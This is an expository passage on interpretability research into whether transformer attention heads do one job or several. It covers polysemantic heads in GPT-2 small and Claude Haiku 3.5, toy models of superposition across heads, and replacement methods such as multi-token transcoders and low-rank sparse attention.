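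Training does not force each head to do a single job either. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* (2026) studied transformers trained on artificial sequences generated by several independent hidden factors. The correct computation was known in advance, and the models represented the factors in separate subspaces of the residual stream. Even so, some heads handled one factor, some handled several, and some worked jointly on the same factor. The training task determined only the total contribution required from the heads. How they divided it depended on the data, the number of heads and the course of training.

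### Counting jobs in GPT-2 small

In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to count how many heads in a language model have more than one job. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each attention layer of GPT-2 small. Each of a layer's 12 heads computes a 64-dimensional weighted average of value vectors, and the autoencoder's input was all 12 averages concatenated into one 768-dimensional vector. About 3 to 21 features were active at a time, depending on the layer.

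The researchers took the vectors before the output matrix, where each head still has its own 64 positions. Every feature direction d therefore consists of 12 slices, one per head, and the length of a slice indicates how much that head contributes to the feature. The share of head k is

share_k = ‖d_k‖ / (‖d_1‖ + ‖d_2‖ + … + ‖d_12‖)

If a feature's slice has length 0.8 for one head, 0.2 for another and zero for the rest, the first head's share is 80 per cent. After the output matrix, all the heads' contributions add up in the same coordinates, so this simple division is no longer possible.

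For each of the model's 144 heads, Kissane and colleagues took the ten features in which the head had the largest share and read examples of text that activated them. In 14 heads, all ten features were closely related. For example, the features of head 8.1 all involved copying a preposition from earlier in the text, such as "with", "from" or "to". The researchers concluded that about 90 per cent of heads do at least two different tasks.

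That percentage depends on how strictly one defines "single-purpose". Another eight heads had only one or two features that didn't fit, and counting them as single-purpose would lower the estimate to 85 per cent. Head 5.10 is harder to classify. Each of its ten features recognized some context and promoted words related to it. The researchers counted the head as polysemantic because some of the contexts were unrelated, but they thought one could also describe it as a general "context" head.

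Ten features are also a small sample. A head may have another job that doesn't appear among its top ten, so related features are only weak evidence that it has one job. Unrelated features are better evidence that it has several, but they may be instances of a single rule that the reader hasn't recognized. For example, the autoencoders found hundreds of features of the type "'board' comes next by induction", each for a different token. Someone who had never heard of induction might see only a list of unrelated words. The researchers could also interpret only about 80 per cent of the features they sampled.

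The autoencoder features of head 10.2 suggested that it copied digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and also helped complete the random-looking characters at the end of web links. Kissane and colleagues tested this without the autoencoder by writing prompts for each task and removing the heads in layer 10 one at a time. Removing head 10.2 raised the model's loss the most on both tasks. This confirms that the head matters for two quite different types of text, but not that it handles them by different mechanisms.

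The attention patterns of a head in a four-layer model without MLP layers give similar evidence. In about five million classified rows of its attention table, the head most often attended to the last few tokens. In other rows, it did induction or attended from the indentation of one line of code to a deeper indentation elsewhere. On prompts built to call for induction, the model's top prediction was correct 93 per cent of the time. Making the head attend only to the start of the text at the token where induction was needed reduced this to 25 per cent. The same change reduced accuracy from 100 to 4 per cent on the indentation prompts, and from 100 to 80 per cent on prompts that called for attention to the previous token.

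Newer models also have such heads. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) examined models that can translate, including EuroLLM 9B and Gemma 3 1B. Some heads attended to several relations between words, or improved translation when the researchers changed the heads' attention to those relations. The same head could help with different grammatical problems and language pairs. Such an improvement shows what a head can pass on when researchers adjust its attention, which may be more than it normally passes on.

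### Three heads in Claude Haiku 3.5

Luger and colleagues built HeadVis, a tool for studying what a head does across ordinary text. A researcher picks a head, often one with an extreme score on some measure, and looks at passages where the head attends strongly. Because an attention score is a product of query and key, the tool can then break it down into a sum of terms, each pairing a feature at the attending token with a feature at the attended token. The largest terms suggest why the head attends there. A similar breakdown of the OV circuit shows which features the head reads and which it writes.

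This works well for the rhyming induction head from the first section. When the head attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", the main pair is a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line and a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The OV circuit then turns "this token is a line break" into "predict a line break". The usual induction score misses such heads because it counts only exact matches. Luger and colleagues also found induction heads that match words across languages, opposites, and family terms such as "aunt" and "uncle".

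The head that measures line length turned out to be less specialized. Earlier work at Anthropic had found that it attends from one line break to a previous one and helps compute the number of characters between them. HeadVis showed that, on ordinary text, it also links the parts of long words and the two parts of years from 1000 to 1999, which the model's tokenizer always splits.

Different tokens can produce similar vectors inside a head, so what look like three jobs might be one. To check this, Luger and colleagues collected the token pairs for which the head wrote the most and recorded its queries, keys and outputs there. They then applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Years, split words and line breaks formed separate clusters in all three sets of vectors. The three behaviours also covered most of the examples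 the researchers looked at.

This is strong evidence that the head is polysemantic, but PCA alone wouldn't establish it, because the directions with the most variation may not be the ones that affect the attention score or that later layers use. A more direct test would be to build three heads that each do one of the jobs and show that together they reproduce the original. Nobody has yet done this for this head. It's also unclear whether superposition is involved. We would expect separate clusters in the outputs without it, but each job might also extend into other heads.

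Even a correctly identified job can have unexpected limits. The attention patterns and the feature pairs both suggested that the head handled all years from 1000 to 1999. When Luger and colleagues tried every year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

The answer-selection head led to the opposite correction. In earlier work on multiple-choice questions, it attended to the correct option and copied that option's label to the output. But none of the ordinary-text passages that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. It was also active in other contexts, such as code that classified sentiment and a dialogue between two speakers. Its queries, keys and outputs formed one continuous cloud under PCA, with no clusters to suggest separate jobs.

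In each feature pair, the attended token carried some mark of relevant content, and the attending token was about to produce content that matched the mark. The OV circuit always copied information from the attended token. But the features differed completely between situations, and the query feature for multiple-choice questions was never active together with the key feature for sentiment. The head could therefore have one general job, or many specific jobs of the same form.

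To help decide between these, Luger and colleagues looked at how the head's weights transform the features. A head computes its score from the key W_K x, which has far fewer dimensions than the stream vector x. If W_K maps two features to nearly the same key, the head gives them nearly the same score, however different they are in the stream. The features whose keys were closest to that of "correct answer" were other types of relevant content, even though they were almost at right angles to it in the stream. The queries showed the same pattern. For the line-length head's job involving years, by contrast, the closest features were all about years.

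This gives a more principled way to count jobs than asking whether a human reader sees the inputs as related. By this test, the answer-selection head probably has one job, although a reader of its features might list dozens. Luger and colleagues call that their best guess, and they examined only a handful of examples. They don't yet have a description precise enough to test on new text. In a fourth head, which attends between place names, they could explain only part of the behaviour.

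If a head with one general rule can look like a collection of unrelated features, some of the heads counted in the 90 per cent estimate for GPT-2 small may be less polysemantic than they seemed. Other heads, such as the line-length head, do have separate jobs. We can't tell from these two examples how common each type is, because Luger and colleagues chose heads that earlier studies had singled out or that stood out in the tool.

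### Names taken from narrow prompts

Researchers often name a head after studying it on one type of prompt, which makes it easier to isolate a behaviour. "Line-width head" and "answer-selection head" are two such names. The first left out two of the head's jobs, and the second described a special case of a broader job. Olah ran into a similar problem in Anthropic's early days, when he studied how language models do arithmetic by looking only at arithmetic expressions. Clear patterns appeared quickly, but on ordinary text the components he had identified did other things, which were often their main jobs. Olah describes the investigation as very casual, but it worried him that the account was misleading and not just incomplete.

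Narrow prompts can also make a head seem stranger than it is. Several studies found heads in GPT-2 small that consistently pushed the model away from the correct answer, and called them "negative name movers" or "anti-induction heads" depending on the task. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied one of these heads, 10.7, on text like the model's training data. They found that it has one main role: when earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, the head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers the word's score. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers predict "love" again, and the head lowers that prediction enough for "war" to rank higher. The earlier studies used tasks where the correct answer was a repeated word, so the head lowered its score too.

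McDougall and colleagues measured how much of the head this explains by removing everything else it does. They kept its attention only to the 5 per cent of earlier tokens that the model most strongly predicted would come next, and kept only the part of its output that lowered the scores of those same tokens. Then they compared the model's predictions with the original ones, using the KL divergence described in the previous section:

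share explained = 1 − (divergence with only copy suppression kept) / (divergence with the head's direct effect removed)

The result was 76.9 per cent. The other 23 per cent could be a different job, or copy suppression that the simplified version didn't capture. Still, few heads have an explanation tested this thoroughly on general text, and this result suggests that at least some heads have a single main role.

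A control experiment can sometimes show that a head has been mislabeled, without a survey of ordinary text. In *The Anxiety of Influence*, Balogh (2026) looked for heads in GPT-2 small that detect whether a word has appeared before. In sentences such as "The doctor examined the patient and the doctor prescribed medicine", head 3.0 attended from the second "doctor" to the first about 51 times as strongly as it attended between unrelated words. It also seemed to make more mistakes as the number of different words grew, as a detector with limited memory would. But the texts with more different words were also longer. When Balogh kept the length fixed, the head responded to every new word as if it were a repeat, even with only five different words before it, because it was attending to earlier text in general. Three other heads passed the control.

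### Whether induction heads have one job

Induction heads are the best-known named attention heads, but their name may not describe everything they do. Another participant in the forum discussion that produced the ACQT example argued that these heads do induction when text repeats, but also do an unknown amount of other work by other means. On this view, the standard account of induction heads has the same weakness as an account based on narrow prompts, although repetition is much more common in ordinary text than multiple-choice questions are.

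Olah disagreed in part. He thinks most induction heads are at least primarily induction heads, and that previous-token heads are an even clearer example of heads with one job, especially in larger models. He based this on informally looking at their behaviour on many random pieces of text. He also distinguished between a head that has several jobs and a head that someone has described imprecisely. If a researcher says that a neuron detects golden retrievers, and it turns out to detect floppy ears on several breeds of dog, the description was wrong but the neuron still has only one job.

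Some later findings about induction heads are refinements of this type. GPT-2 small has two induction heads in layer 5, and Kissane and colleagues investigated why. Their autoencoder features suggested that head 5.1 requires a longer match, so that it continues "A B C … A B" with C, but often not after a one-token match. On random repeated tokens, head 5.1's average attention to the correct token rose from below 0.3 for one-token matches to above 0.7 for longer ones, while head 5.5's was already 0.7 for one-token matches. They also changed one token in real text to reduce longer matches to one-token matches. The attention of head 5.1 fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while that of head 5.5 was still 0.43. "Induction head" is therefore too coarse a description of head 5.1, but these results don't show that it does a second, unrelated job.

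Other evidence suggests that induction heads work in the same way on many different tokens. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared the parts that Pythia models use to copy common and rare tokens. In the model with about one billion parameters, every induction head was among the parts shared by all the frequency groups. In a smaller model, seven of eight were. These results make it less likely that each induction head serves only some types of token, but they don't show what the heads do when there is nothing to copy.

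A survey of all 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B, an open language model, fits less well with Olah's view. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, ran the model on passages from four novels and sorted each head's attention into twelve categories by where the attended token was, including the previous token, the token that induction would pick out, and various ranges of distance. Oskin left out attention to default tokens, which receive most of a head's attention when it has nothing to add. The median head gave only 23 per cent of its remaining attention to its largest category. The previous token was the largest category for 214 heads, but only one head in the model gave nearly all of its remaining attention to any single category.

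Many of these heads may have fewer jobs than the survey suggests. A head that always attends to the subject of the sentence would have one job, but its attention would fall into several ranges of distance because the subject isn't always equally far away. When Oskin merged the twelve categories into four, 191 heads came close to attending only to nearby text. This explanation doesn't work for previous-token heads, since one of the categories matches their supposed job exactly. But the survey measured only where heads attend, and a previous-token head could spread much of its attention over other tokens and still write little from them if their value vectors are small. Testing Olah's claim properly would require measuring what these heads write on ordinary text, as McDougall and colleagues did for head 10.7.

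Olah conceded that induction heads may well be slightly polysemantic, with one strong main job, and that this is hard to distinguish from having only one job. He thinks the difference is small for many purposes. A head's weaker jobs will interfere only mildly when a researcher traces how the main one works. The components in his arithmetic study were a more serious problem, because the job he had found was often not the main one.

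## Toy models of one job shared among several heads

The heads in an attention layer add their outputs to the same residual stream, so several heads can together produce a result that none produces alone. To study this, researchers have trained toy models, which are small networks that learn an artificial task with known rules. The first toy model seemed to show heads storing rules in superposition, but two months later the researchers who built it found a simpler explanation. Since then, researchers have disagreed about which kinds of sharing count as superposition.

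### Rules that share a source token

In May 2023, Adam Jermyn, Chris Olah and Tom Henighan of Anthropic used toy models to look for attention superposition. They used the term "attentional features" for relationships between two tokens that may correspond to a combination of several heads.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* describes training small one-layer transformers on random sequences in which certain skip-trigrams occurred more often than chance. One such skip-trigram is [0] … [1] → [4], where each bracketed number is a token. If [0] has appeared earlier and the current token is [1], the next token is likely to be [4]. Another is [0] … [2] → [5].

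A single head that attends to [0] can't follow both rules. Its OV circuit receives only the vector of [0], so it raises [4] and [5] in the same proportion whether [1] or [2] is attending. The head can attend more strongly from [1] than from [2], but this changes only the size of its output. A head in the one-layer language models produced "keep … in bay" for the same reason. Jermyn, Olah and Henighan call a set of rules "OV-incoherent" if the rules share a source token but need different outputs depending on which token is attending.

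When the data contained more of these rules than the model had heads, the model spread each rule over at least two heads. The three researchers interpreted this as superposition and warned that studying one head alone could be misleading. They could make sense of the weights only in models trained on a few rules, and they didn't yet know what procedure the models had learned.

### The two-head solution

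Tom Conerly, Jermyn and Olah found that procedure by studying a simpler model with two heads, which they described in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023*. The first head always attends from the current token to itself and raises the output that would be correct if [0] had appeared earlier. If [0] did appear earlier, the second head attends to it and writes nothing. Otherwise, the second head attends to the current token and subtracts what the first head added.

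Suppose there are 12 tokens in the vocabulary and the first head raises a logit by 6:

| Text | First head | Second head | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0] … [1] | +6 to [4] | nothing | +6 to [4] |
| [0] … [2] | +6 to [5] | nothing | +6 to [5] |
| [1], no earlier [0] | +6 to [4] | −6 to [4] | 0 |
| [2], no earlier [0] | +6 to [5] | −6 to [5] | 0 |

In the first two rows, the softmax gives the correct token about 97 per cent of the probability. In the last two, it gives all 12 tokens equal probability, which is the best possible prediction for random text.

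The second head needs a priority rule like those in the ACQT example in the previous section. If its score is 20 for [0], 10 for the current token and zero for everything else, [0] gets nearly all the attention when it is present, and the current token gets nearly all of it otherwise.

A third rule, such as [0] … [3] → [6], doesn't require a third head. The first head raises [6] at the token [3], and the second head cancels this when [0] is absent. Two heads can implement a large number of these rules without error because all the rules depend on one condition, whether [0] has appeared. The researchers had compared the number of rules with the number of heads, but adding a rule of this kind doesn't add a condition to check.

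An ordinary one-layer transformer might need only one head. The first head's output depends only on the current token, and the direct path from embedding to unembedding can also produce predictions of that type. The toy models of May 2023 had trivial embeddings and unembeddings, so the heads had to produce those predictions.

After finding the solution, Conerly, Jermyn and Olah were no longer sure that "attention head superposition" was the best description, at least if superposition means features stored as overlapping directions. In their solution, each head has a job that can be stated in a sentence, and the cancellation is part of the procedure rather than unwanted interference.

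One critic took the episode as a warning that a computation may look spread across heads only because the researcher has divided it into the wrong units, in this case skip-trigrams. By this critic's definition, superposition requires more sparse features than dimensions, so that no linear transformation can recover them all. A model that spreads one thing over several components doesn't meet that condition.

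The trained models were less tidy than the table. They divided the skip-trigrams between the two heads. For example, head A could predict at [1] and cancel at [2], while head B did the reverse. We could still explain such a model completely, but neither head would have a simple description by itself.

Removing a head can also lead to the wrong conclusion. On texts that contain [0], removing the cancelling head changes nothing, because it writes nothing there. When [0] is absent, removing the head makes the model predict [4] after every [1]. A researcher who tested only examples of the rule would wrongly conclude that this head played no part in it.

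### Ten answers from two heads

Greenspan and Wynroe, whose work Anthropic cited in January 2024, tried a different type of task from OV-incoherent rules, where the output depends on which token is attending. In their task, the attending token was always [0], and the model had to use two earlier tokens together. Each sequence contained two "signal" tokens from [1] to [4], possibly the same one twice, mixed with irrelevant tokens. At [0], the model had to output a token that stood for the pair. There are ten possible pairs if order doesn't matter.

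A one-layer model with two heads of five dimensions each learned to do this perfectly. Each head ranked the signal tokens and attended only to the highest-ranked one present. The first head's order was 2, 3, 4, 1, and the second's was the reverse, 1, 4, 3, 2, so when the two signal tokens differed, each head attended to a different one.

Suppose the sequence contains 3 and 4. The first head attends to 3. It would have attended to 2 if there had been one, so the pair can't include 2, and the head raises the outputs for (1, 3), (3, 3) and (3, 4). The second head attends to 4, which it does only when there is no 1, so it raises (2, 4), (3, 4) and (4, 4). Only (3, 4) is raised by both. The same procedure gives a single answer for each of the other nine pairs. If the sequence contains 3 twice, for example, the first head raises (1, 3), (3, 3) and (3, 4), while the second raises (2, 3) and (3,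 3).

A head's output from 3 therefore depends on tokens it isn't attending to. Greenspan and Wynroe called this "OV-coherent" superposition. It shows that the attention pattern and the OV circuit can depend closely on each other, since attention to 3 also indicates that every token the head ranks higher is absent.

A critic showed that one head with at least four dimensions could do the whole task. The head attends equally to both signal tokens, and each token adds to the score of every pair that contains it. In one version, a 3 adds 3 to the score of (3, 3) and 2 to the scores of (1, 3), (2, 3) and (3, 4), and the other tokens work likewise. When the text contains 3 and 4, (3, 4) scores 2 + 2 = 4, while (3, 3) and (4, 4) score 3, the other pairs with a 3 or a 4 score 2, and the rest score 0. When the text contains 3 twice, (3, 3) scores 6 and the other pairs with a 3 score 4. The head actually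 averages the contributions instead of adding them, which halves every score but leaves their order unchanged.

The critic concluded that the model had split a task that would fit in one head, and that having ten pairs and two heads was no evidence of superposition. One of the two researchers replied that they had known about the single-head solution, but the trained model still used two heads even when one was large enough. The model also solved the task perfectly with two one-dimensional heads, where the single-head solution isn't available. But the researcher had come to agree that sharing and interference aren't enough for true superposition, and was less impressed by the result in retrospect.

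Some tasks need more than one head, depending on what happens to the heads' output. *Attention-based representations for multi-task computation* (2026) discusses the two-bit logical functions AND, which is 1 if both bits are 1, and OR, which is 1 if at least one is. A single head followed by a linear classifier can easily compute either, but it can't compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one bit is 1. Two heads can compute XOR because it equals OR minus AND. If a neural network follows the head instead of a linear classifier, one head with enough dimensions or numerical precision can support essentially any function. It is therefore hard to say that a layer in a deep transformer must divide a job among its heads without knowing what the later layers can do with the result.

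### Five features squeezed into two heads

In the first two toy models, the finding that there were fewer heads than rules depended on how the researchers counted the task's rules. In January 2024, Jermyn, Olah and Conerly avoided this weakness by fixing the attentional features in advance. They created five artificial heads, each with its own OV matrix and a random attention pattern for every sample. These heads were the "true" features, and the target was the sum of their outputs, passed through a ReLU. The researchers then trained a model with only two heads to reproduce the target.

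The model learned a table of ten numbers, called a mixing matrix, which specified how much of each feature went into each head. It used the same numbers to combine the five attention patterns into two and the five OV matrices into two. We can write the two numbers for feature i as a vector m_i. Multiplying everything out gives the combined output of the two heads:

Σ_i Σ_j (m_i · m_j) Aⁱ ⊗ Wʲ

Here Aⁱ is the attention pattern of feature i and Wʲ is the OV matrix of feature j. In the terms where i = j, a feature's information moves along its own pattern, as it should. The other terms are interference, in which one feature's information moves along another feature's pattern. Interference would disappear completely only if the five vectors were all at right angles to one another, which is impossible in two dimensions.

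The dot products m_i · m_j play the same role here as the matrix WᵀW in the networks that learned triangles and pentagons. When Anthropic's researchers plotted the five vectors as points in a plane, the result strongly resembled the geometry those networks had learned. This is a much better example of superposition than the skip-trigram models, because there really are more features than heads and the overlap causes unavoidable interference.

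Superposition appeared only under certain conditions. The attention patterns were highly sparse, meaning each feature seldom attended to anything. It was also important for the OV matrices to be sparse, with most entries zero. Models with dense OV matrices tended not to show signs of superposition.

An invented case suggests why. Suppose the five vectors have length 1 and are evenly spaced around a circle, 72 degrees apart. The dot product of two neighbours is then 0.31, and that of two vectors further apart is −0.81. If only the first feature attends from one token to another, whose stream vector is x, the layer should write W¹x. It actually writes

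W¹x + 0.31 W²x − 0.81 W³x − 0.81 W⁴x + 0.31 W⁵x

If the matrices are sparse, the four extra terms overlap with W¹x in few coordinates, and the ReLU removes many of the negative values in the others, but if the matrices are dense, the extra terms distort every coordinate.

However, the model leaves out the hardest part of attention, which is computing the pattern from queries and keys. It receives the five attention patterns and only has to mix them. The vectors in the invented case also need negative entries, since vectors with only positive entries can't have a negative dot product. A head would then sometimes need negative attention weights, which a softmax can't produce. The experiment shows that superposition across heads can be a good solution once the patterns are available, but not that real heads can form those patterns. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues later tested the idea on a real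 language model in *Progress on Attention*, using a tool that also combines attention patterns linearly.

### Separating shared rules with gates

If several heads share a rule, one remedy is to train a replacement layer that doesn't allow sharing. In 2023, another group of researchers tried this on the OV-incoherent skip-trigrams. One of their models, which had a single layer with four heads, had learned five rules. Four of the rules each worked through a single head, while the fifth, [0] … [4] → [9], depended on all four heads.

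Their replacement, a "gated attention block", had eight heads. Each head had a gate for each pair of tokens, and the block multiplied the head's attention weight for that pair by the gate's value. Much as in attention, the block computed this value by taking the dot product of two learned vectors, one for the attending token and one for the attended token. It then clipped the result to between 0 and 1.

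The researchers trained the block to reproduce the output of the original layer, with a penalty for having several gates open on the same pair of tokens. For gates g₁, g₂ and so on, the penalty is

(g₁^0.6 + g₂^0.6 + …)^(1/0.6)

One fully open gate has a penalty of 1. Two half-open gates let the same total attention through but have a combined penalty of about 1.59, so the penalty is lower with one head per pair.

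After training, each of the five rules worked through one head. For [0] … [4] → [9], the researchers could remove any combination of the other seven heads, and [9] remained the model's top prediction. They had similar success with other toy models, including some whose weights they set by hand to contain superposition.

This shows that a different set of heads can carry out the same rules separately, but not that the original model represented them separately. The penalty favors one head per pair of tokens, whatever the original procedure was. If a layer used the two-head solution of July 2023, a gated block might replace its two understandable jobs with a longer list of separate skip-trigrams. The researchers didn't investigate how the original trained models had encoded the rules.

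A commenter noted that gated blocks seemed designed for the superposition that occurs with skip-trigrams and might not work on other types. The researchers agreed that the method couldn't yet handle sharing across layers, because it replaces one layer at a time and penalizes only heads in that layer. It also needs at least as many heads as there are behaviours to separate, a number the researchers knew in the toy models because they had written the rules.

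### Independent factors without independent heads

Many of these disputes were about whether the researchers had chosen the right units. Later work used tasks where theory predicts what a good model must represent. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) generated sequences from five hidden processes, or factors, running in parallel. At each step, three of the factors each produced one of three symbols, and the other two each produced one of four. Each combination of symbols had its own token, so there were 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 432 tokens. The model received only a token such as 347, with nothing to indicate that it stood for five symbols.

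To predict the next token, the model has to estimate the hidden state of each of the five factors. Each estimate consists of three numbers, but only two can vary freely because the estimate is normalized, so keeping the five estimates separate takes ten dimensions. A single estimate covering every combination of states would take 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions.

The trained models kept the factors in separate, orthogonal subspaces of the residual stream. About ten dimensions accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in their activations, whereas the combined estimate would have needed 135. Shai and colleagues got similar results with a stream 480 dimensions wide, so the models didn't separate the factors just because they had too few dimensions.

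With such a clean division in the stream, we might expect to find one head, or one group of heads, per factor. But the heads in *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* didn't always divide the work that way, because the model's predictions depend on what all the heads together add to each factor's subspace. If P_f is the matrix that keeps only the part of a vector in the subspace of factor f, the heads' total contribution at token i is

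Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij P_f W_OV^h x_j

Theory determines the value of this sum for each factor, but not the individual terms.

The attention that a factor needs depends on how its past affects its future. As *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (2025) points out, the ideal way to estimate a hidden state is to update the estimate after every token, but a transformer's attention layers process tokens in parallel. In simple processes, the information from a token is multiplied at each step by λ, an eigenvalue of the process, so the layer can weight the token k steps back by λᵏ. If λ is negative, these weights alternate in sign. A single head can't produce this pattern, because its attention weights are never negative and its OV matrix is the same at every distance.

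Before training models on pairs of such factors, researchers predicted how many heads each pair would need. Two factors with λ = 0.7 should be able to share one head, since they need the same attention pattern. Factors with 0.7 and 0.3 should need two heads. Factors with 0.7 and −0.3 should need three, but factors with 0.7 and −0.7 should need only two, because their weights differ only in sign. On this reasoning, similarity in meaning does not affect whether two factors share a head.

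The last case also shows why the division isn't unique. The two factors need these weights, leaving aside an overall scale:

| Steps back | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Factor 1 (λ = 0.7)** | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| **Factor 2 (λ = −0.7)** | −0.7 | 0.49 | −0.34 |

In one solution, head A attends only to even distances, with a weight of 0.49 two steps back. Head B attends only to odd distances, with weights of 0.7 and 0.34. Factor 1 is A + B and factor 2 is A − B, so both heads contribute to both factors.

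In another solution, head A attends at all three distances, with weights of 0.7, 0.49 and 0.34, and head B is the same as before. Factor 1 is now A, and factor 2 is A − 2B, which at one step back gives 0.7 − 1.4 = −0.7. Head B now contributes only to factor 2, although the model computes exactly the same thing.

The ICML paper's measure, "effective subspace attention", combines the attention patterns with what the OV circuits send to each subspace. In this simplified example, it is the sum of the heads' attention weights, each multiplied by the amount its head contributes to the factor. For factor 2, one step back, the first solution gives 0 − 0.7 and the second gives 0.7 − 1.4, which both equal −0.7. The heads' attention patterns differ between the two models, but this measure shows that the models perform the same computation.

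*Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023) shows how the number of heads in a model that adds five-digit numbers can affect the way they divide the work. With three heads, each had its own attention pattern, and removing any of them made the model worse. With two, one head attended to several pairs of tokens and seemed to combine several tasks. With four, two heads had exactly overlapping patterns, yet removing either raised the loss, so they appeared to be splitting one task. Superposition can't explain this last case, since the model had more heads than it needed.

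Training can also make heads specialize, even when the task would allow them to share a job. In *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) analysed a mathematical model in which the heads start out unspecialized and then align with different directions in the data, one after another. They built it to explain why heads in practice specialize in stages while many remain redundant.

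We can't infer from these toy models how often heads share jobs in language models, because researchers chose the tasks, and sometimes the number of heads, to make sharing possible or necessary. We also can't simply apply effective subspace attention to a language model to find out, because it requires knowing which subspace belongs to which factor. We know the factors in the artificial sequences from theory, but we don't have a list of them for ordinary text.

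## Evidence of shared jobs in trained language models

Nobody has a list of the jobs that attention does in a real language model. Researchers therefore train a second network to divide an attention layer into units, and check how many of the original heads each unit draws on. They have done this in three main ways, and each time many units drew on several heads. Attention superposition would produce this result, but heads can also share work in simpler ways, and some of the sharing may come from the method instead of the model.

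### Giving each feature its own mix of heads

The most direct approach is to replace an attention layer with a much wider one, so that every job can have a head to itself. Jermyn and colleagues began with such an "attention replacement layer". They trained it to reproduce the output of a layer in a language model, and settled on a penalty of this form for each head:

(‖W_QK‖ × ‖W_OV‖)^β, with β between 0.5 and 1

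Here ‖W‖ is the nuclear norm, the sum of W's singular values (the strengths σ in the singular value decomposition described earlier). In theory, this penalty separates unrelated rules but keeps a general rule in one head.

In an invented example, β is 0.75 and all the singular values are 1. If two unrelated skip-trigrams share a head, they need two terms in the QK circuit and two in the OV circuit, for a penalty of (2 × 2)^0.75 = 2.83. Giving each its own head lowers the total penalty to 1 + 1 = 2. An induction rule that can match either of two tokens and copy either of two others also has a penalty of 2.83 in one head. Splitting it into the simplest possible heads takes four, one for each combination of match and copy, and raises the total penalty to 4. Training should therefore split the skip-trigrams and keep the induction rule in one head.

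Some heads in the wide layer carried out specific skip-trigrams, and others seemed to do induction, but the results were always somewhat messy. The researchers found it hard to run so many heads efficiently and had no clear measure for choosing among the many possible versions of the penalty. They still think the approach could work with better training, so its failure is only weak evidence about whether heads share jobs.

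Their next method, the multi-token transcoder, was easier to train because it reuses the attention patterns of the original heads. It receives the residual stream for the whole text, just as the layer does, and learns to predict what the layer adds or what the stream looks like afterwards. Each of its features has a direction to read, a direction d to write, and one weight for every head in the layer. At each token j, the transcoder measures how strongly the feature is present, s_j. It then mixes the heads' attention patterns into a pattern for this feature alone,

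B = c₁A¹ + c₂A² + c₃A³ + …

and adds d, multiplied by Σ_j B_ij s_j, to the output at token i. For example, suppose a feature has weights of 0.6 and 0.4 on two heads, and the heads attend from token i to token j with weights of 0.5 and 0.9. The feature's own attention weight is then 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.66. If the feature has strength 2 at j and is absent elsewhere, the transcoder adds 1.32 times d at i.

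A penalty keeps most features inactive on any given text. The toy model that fit five features into two heads mixed attention patterns in the same way, so how well the transcoder works is a rough test of whether real layers resemble that model.

Jermyn and colleagues trained transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer language model. Many features had clear attention patterns. One attended to surprising items, such as a few 2s in a list of 1s, or the first place where repetitive code breaks its pattern. Features for induction relied mainly on heads already known to do induction. Other features attended positively to the current token and negatively to the one before, which no single head can do. The researchers don't know what these features are for, but suggest they may detect changes from one token to the next.

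To test whether features needed several heads, the researchers trained a version in which each feature could use only the head with its largest weight. This version usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. Its features also attended more often between tokens that seemed unrelated. The researchers said these results moderately increased their belief in attention superposition.

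A difference of that size is plausible if a typical job involves a few heads. When three heads read the same information and write it in the same direction, a regular transcoder can represent this with one feature, while the single-head version may need three. But the same reduction in features would appear if the three heads were doing similar things in parallel. For example, one feature could cover both of the layer 5 induction heads in GPT-2 small when they copy the same word, although a researcher can understand either head alone. The single-head version may also have been harder to train, since a feature that settles on the wrong head early in training could get stuck there.

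The researchers also tested whether it helps to jointly learn where information moves and what information moves. For comparison, they learned features with an ordinary sparse autoencoder, which gets no information about attention, and then passed these features through single heads. The resulting features were substantially harder to interpret than the transcoder's and, except when very few were active, reproduced the layer no better and often much worse. This fits the idea that an attentional feature combines a rule for where to look with particular information to move.

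### Thousands of narrow heads

A multi-token transcoder can show that a feature moves from one token to another, but not why the heads attended there, because it takes their attention patterns as given. The replacement heads in low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa) learn their own queries and keys. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Lorsa layers to predict each attention layer's output from its input in two open models, Pythia-160M and Llama-3.1-8B.

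Each Lorsa head, or unit, reads one direction from the residual stream and writes one direction back. Lorsa replaces the 12 ordinary heads in a Pythia layer with about 6,000 units, and the 32 in a Llama layer with about 32,000. At each token, only the 64 most active units in Pythia, or 128 in Llama, contribute to the output.

Thousands of separate QK circuits would need too many parameters, so groups of units share them. The replacement for each Pythia layer has 96 QK circuits, each shared by 64 units that have identical attention patterns but read and write different directions. He and colleagues checked whether these circuits were just copies of the original heads' circuits. The replacement left 12.4 per cent of the variation in the layer's output unexplained when its circuits were fixed to the originals, and 11.3 per cent when it learned them from a random start, so the learned circuits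 suit the units slightly better.

Many units were narrower versions of known heads. Some did induction only for "ve", only for last names, or only in Italian text. For the prompt "36+62=", three units in Llama responded to the first number. One was active for numbers from 27 to 43, another for numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and a third for numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 fits all three. Three other units identified 62 in the same way.

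The researchers also measured how well a language model could describe the units and predict their activity. In 24 comparisons with sparse-autoencoder features, the units did better in six and worse in three, with no significant difference in the rest. The units are therefore about as interpretable as the features researchers already use.

For each unit in Pythia, He and colleagues then estimated how much of its output came from each of the original heads. They counted the fewest heads that together supplied more than 90 per cent:

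| Original heads needed | Share of units |
|---|---|
| 1 | about a half |
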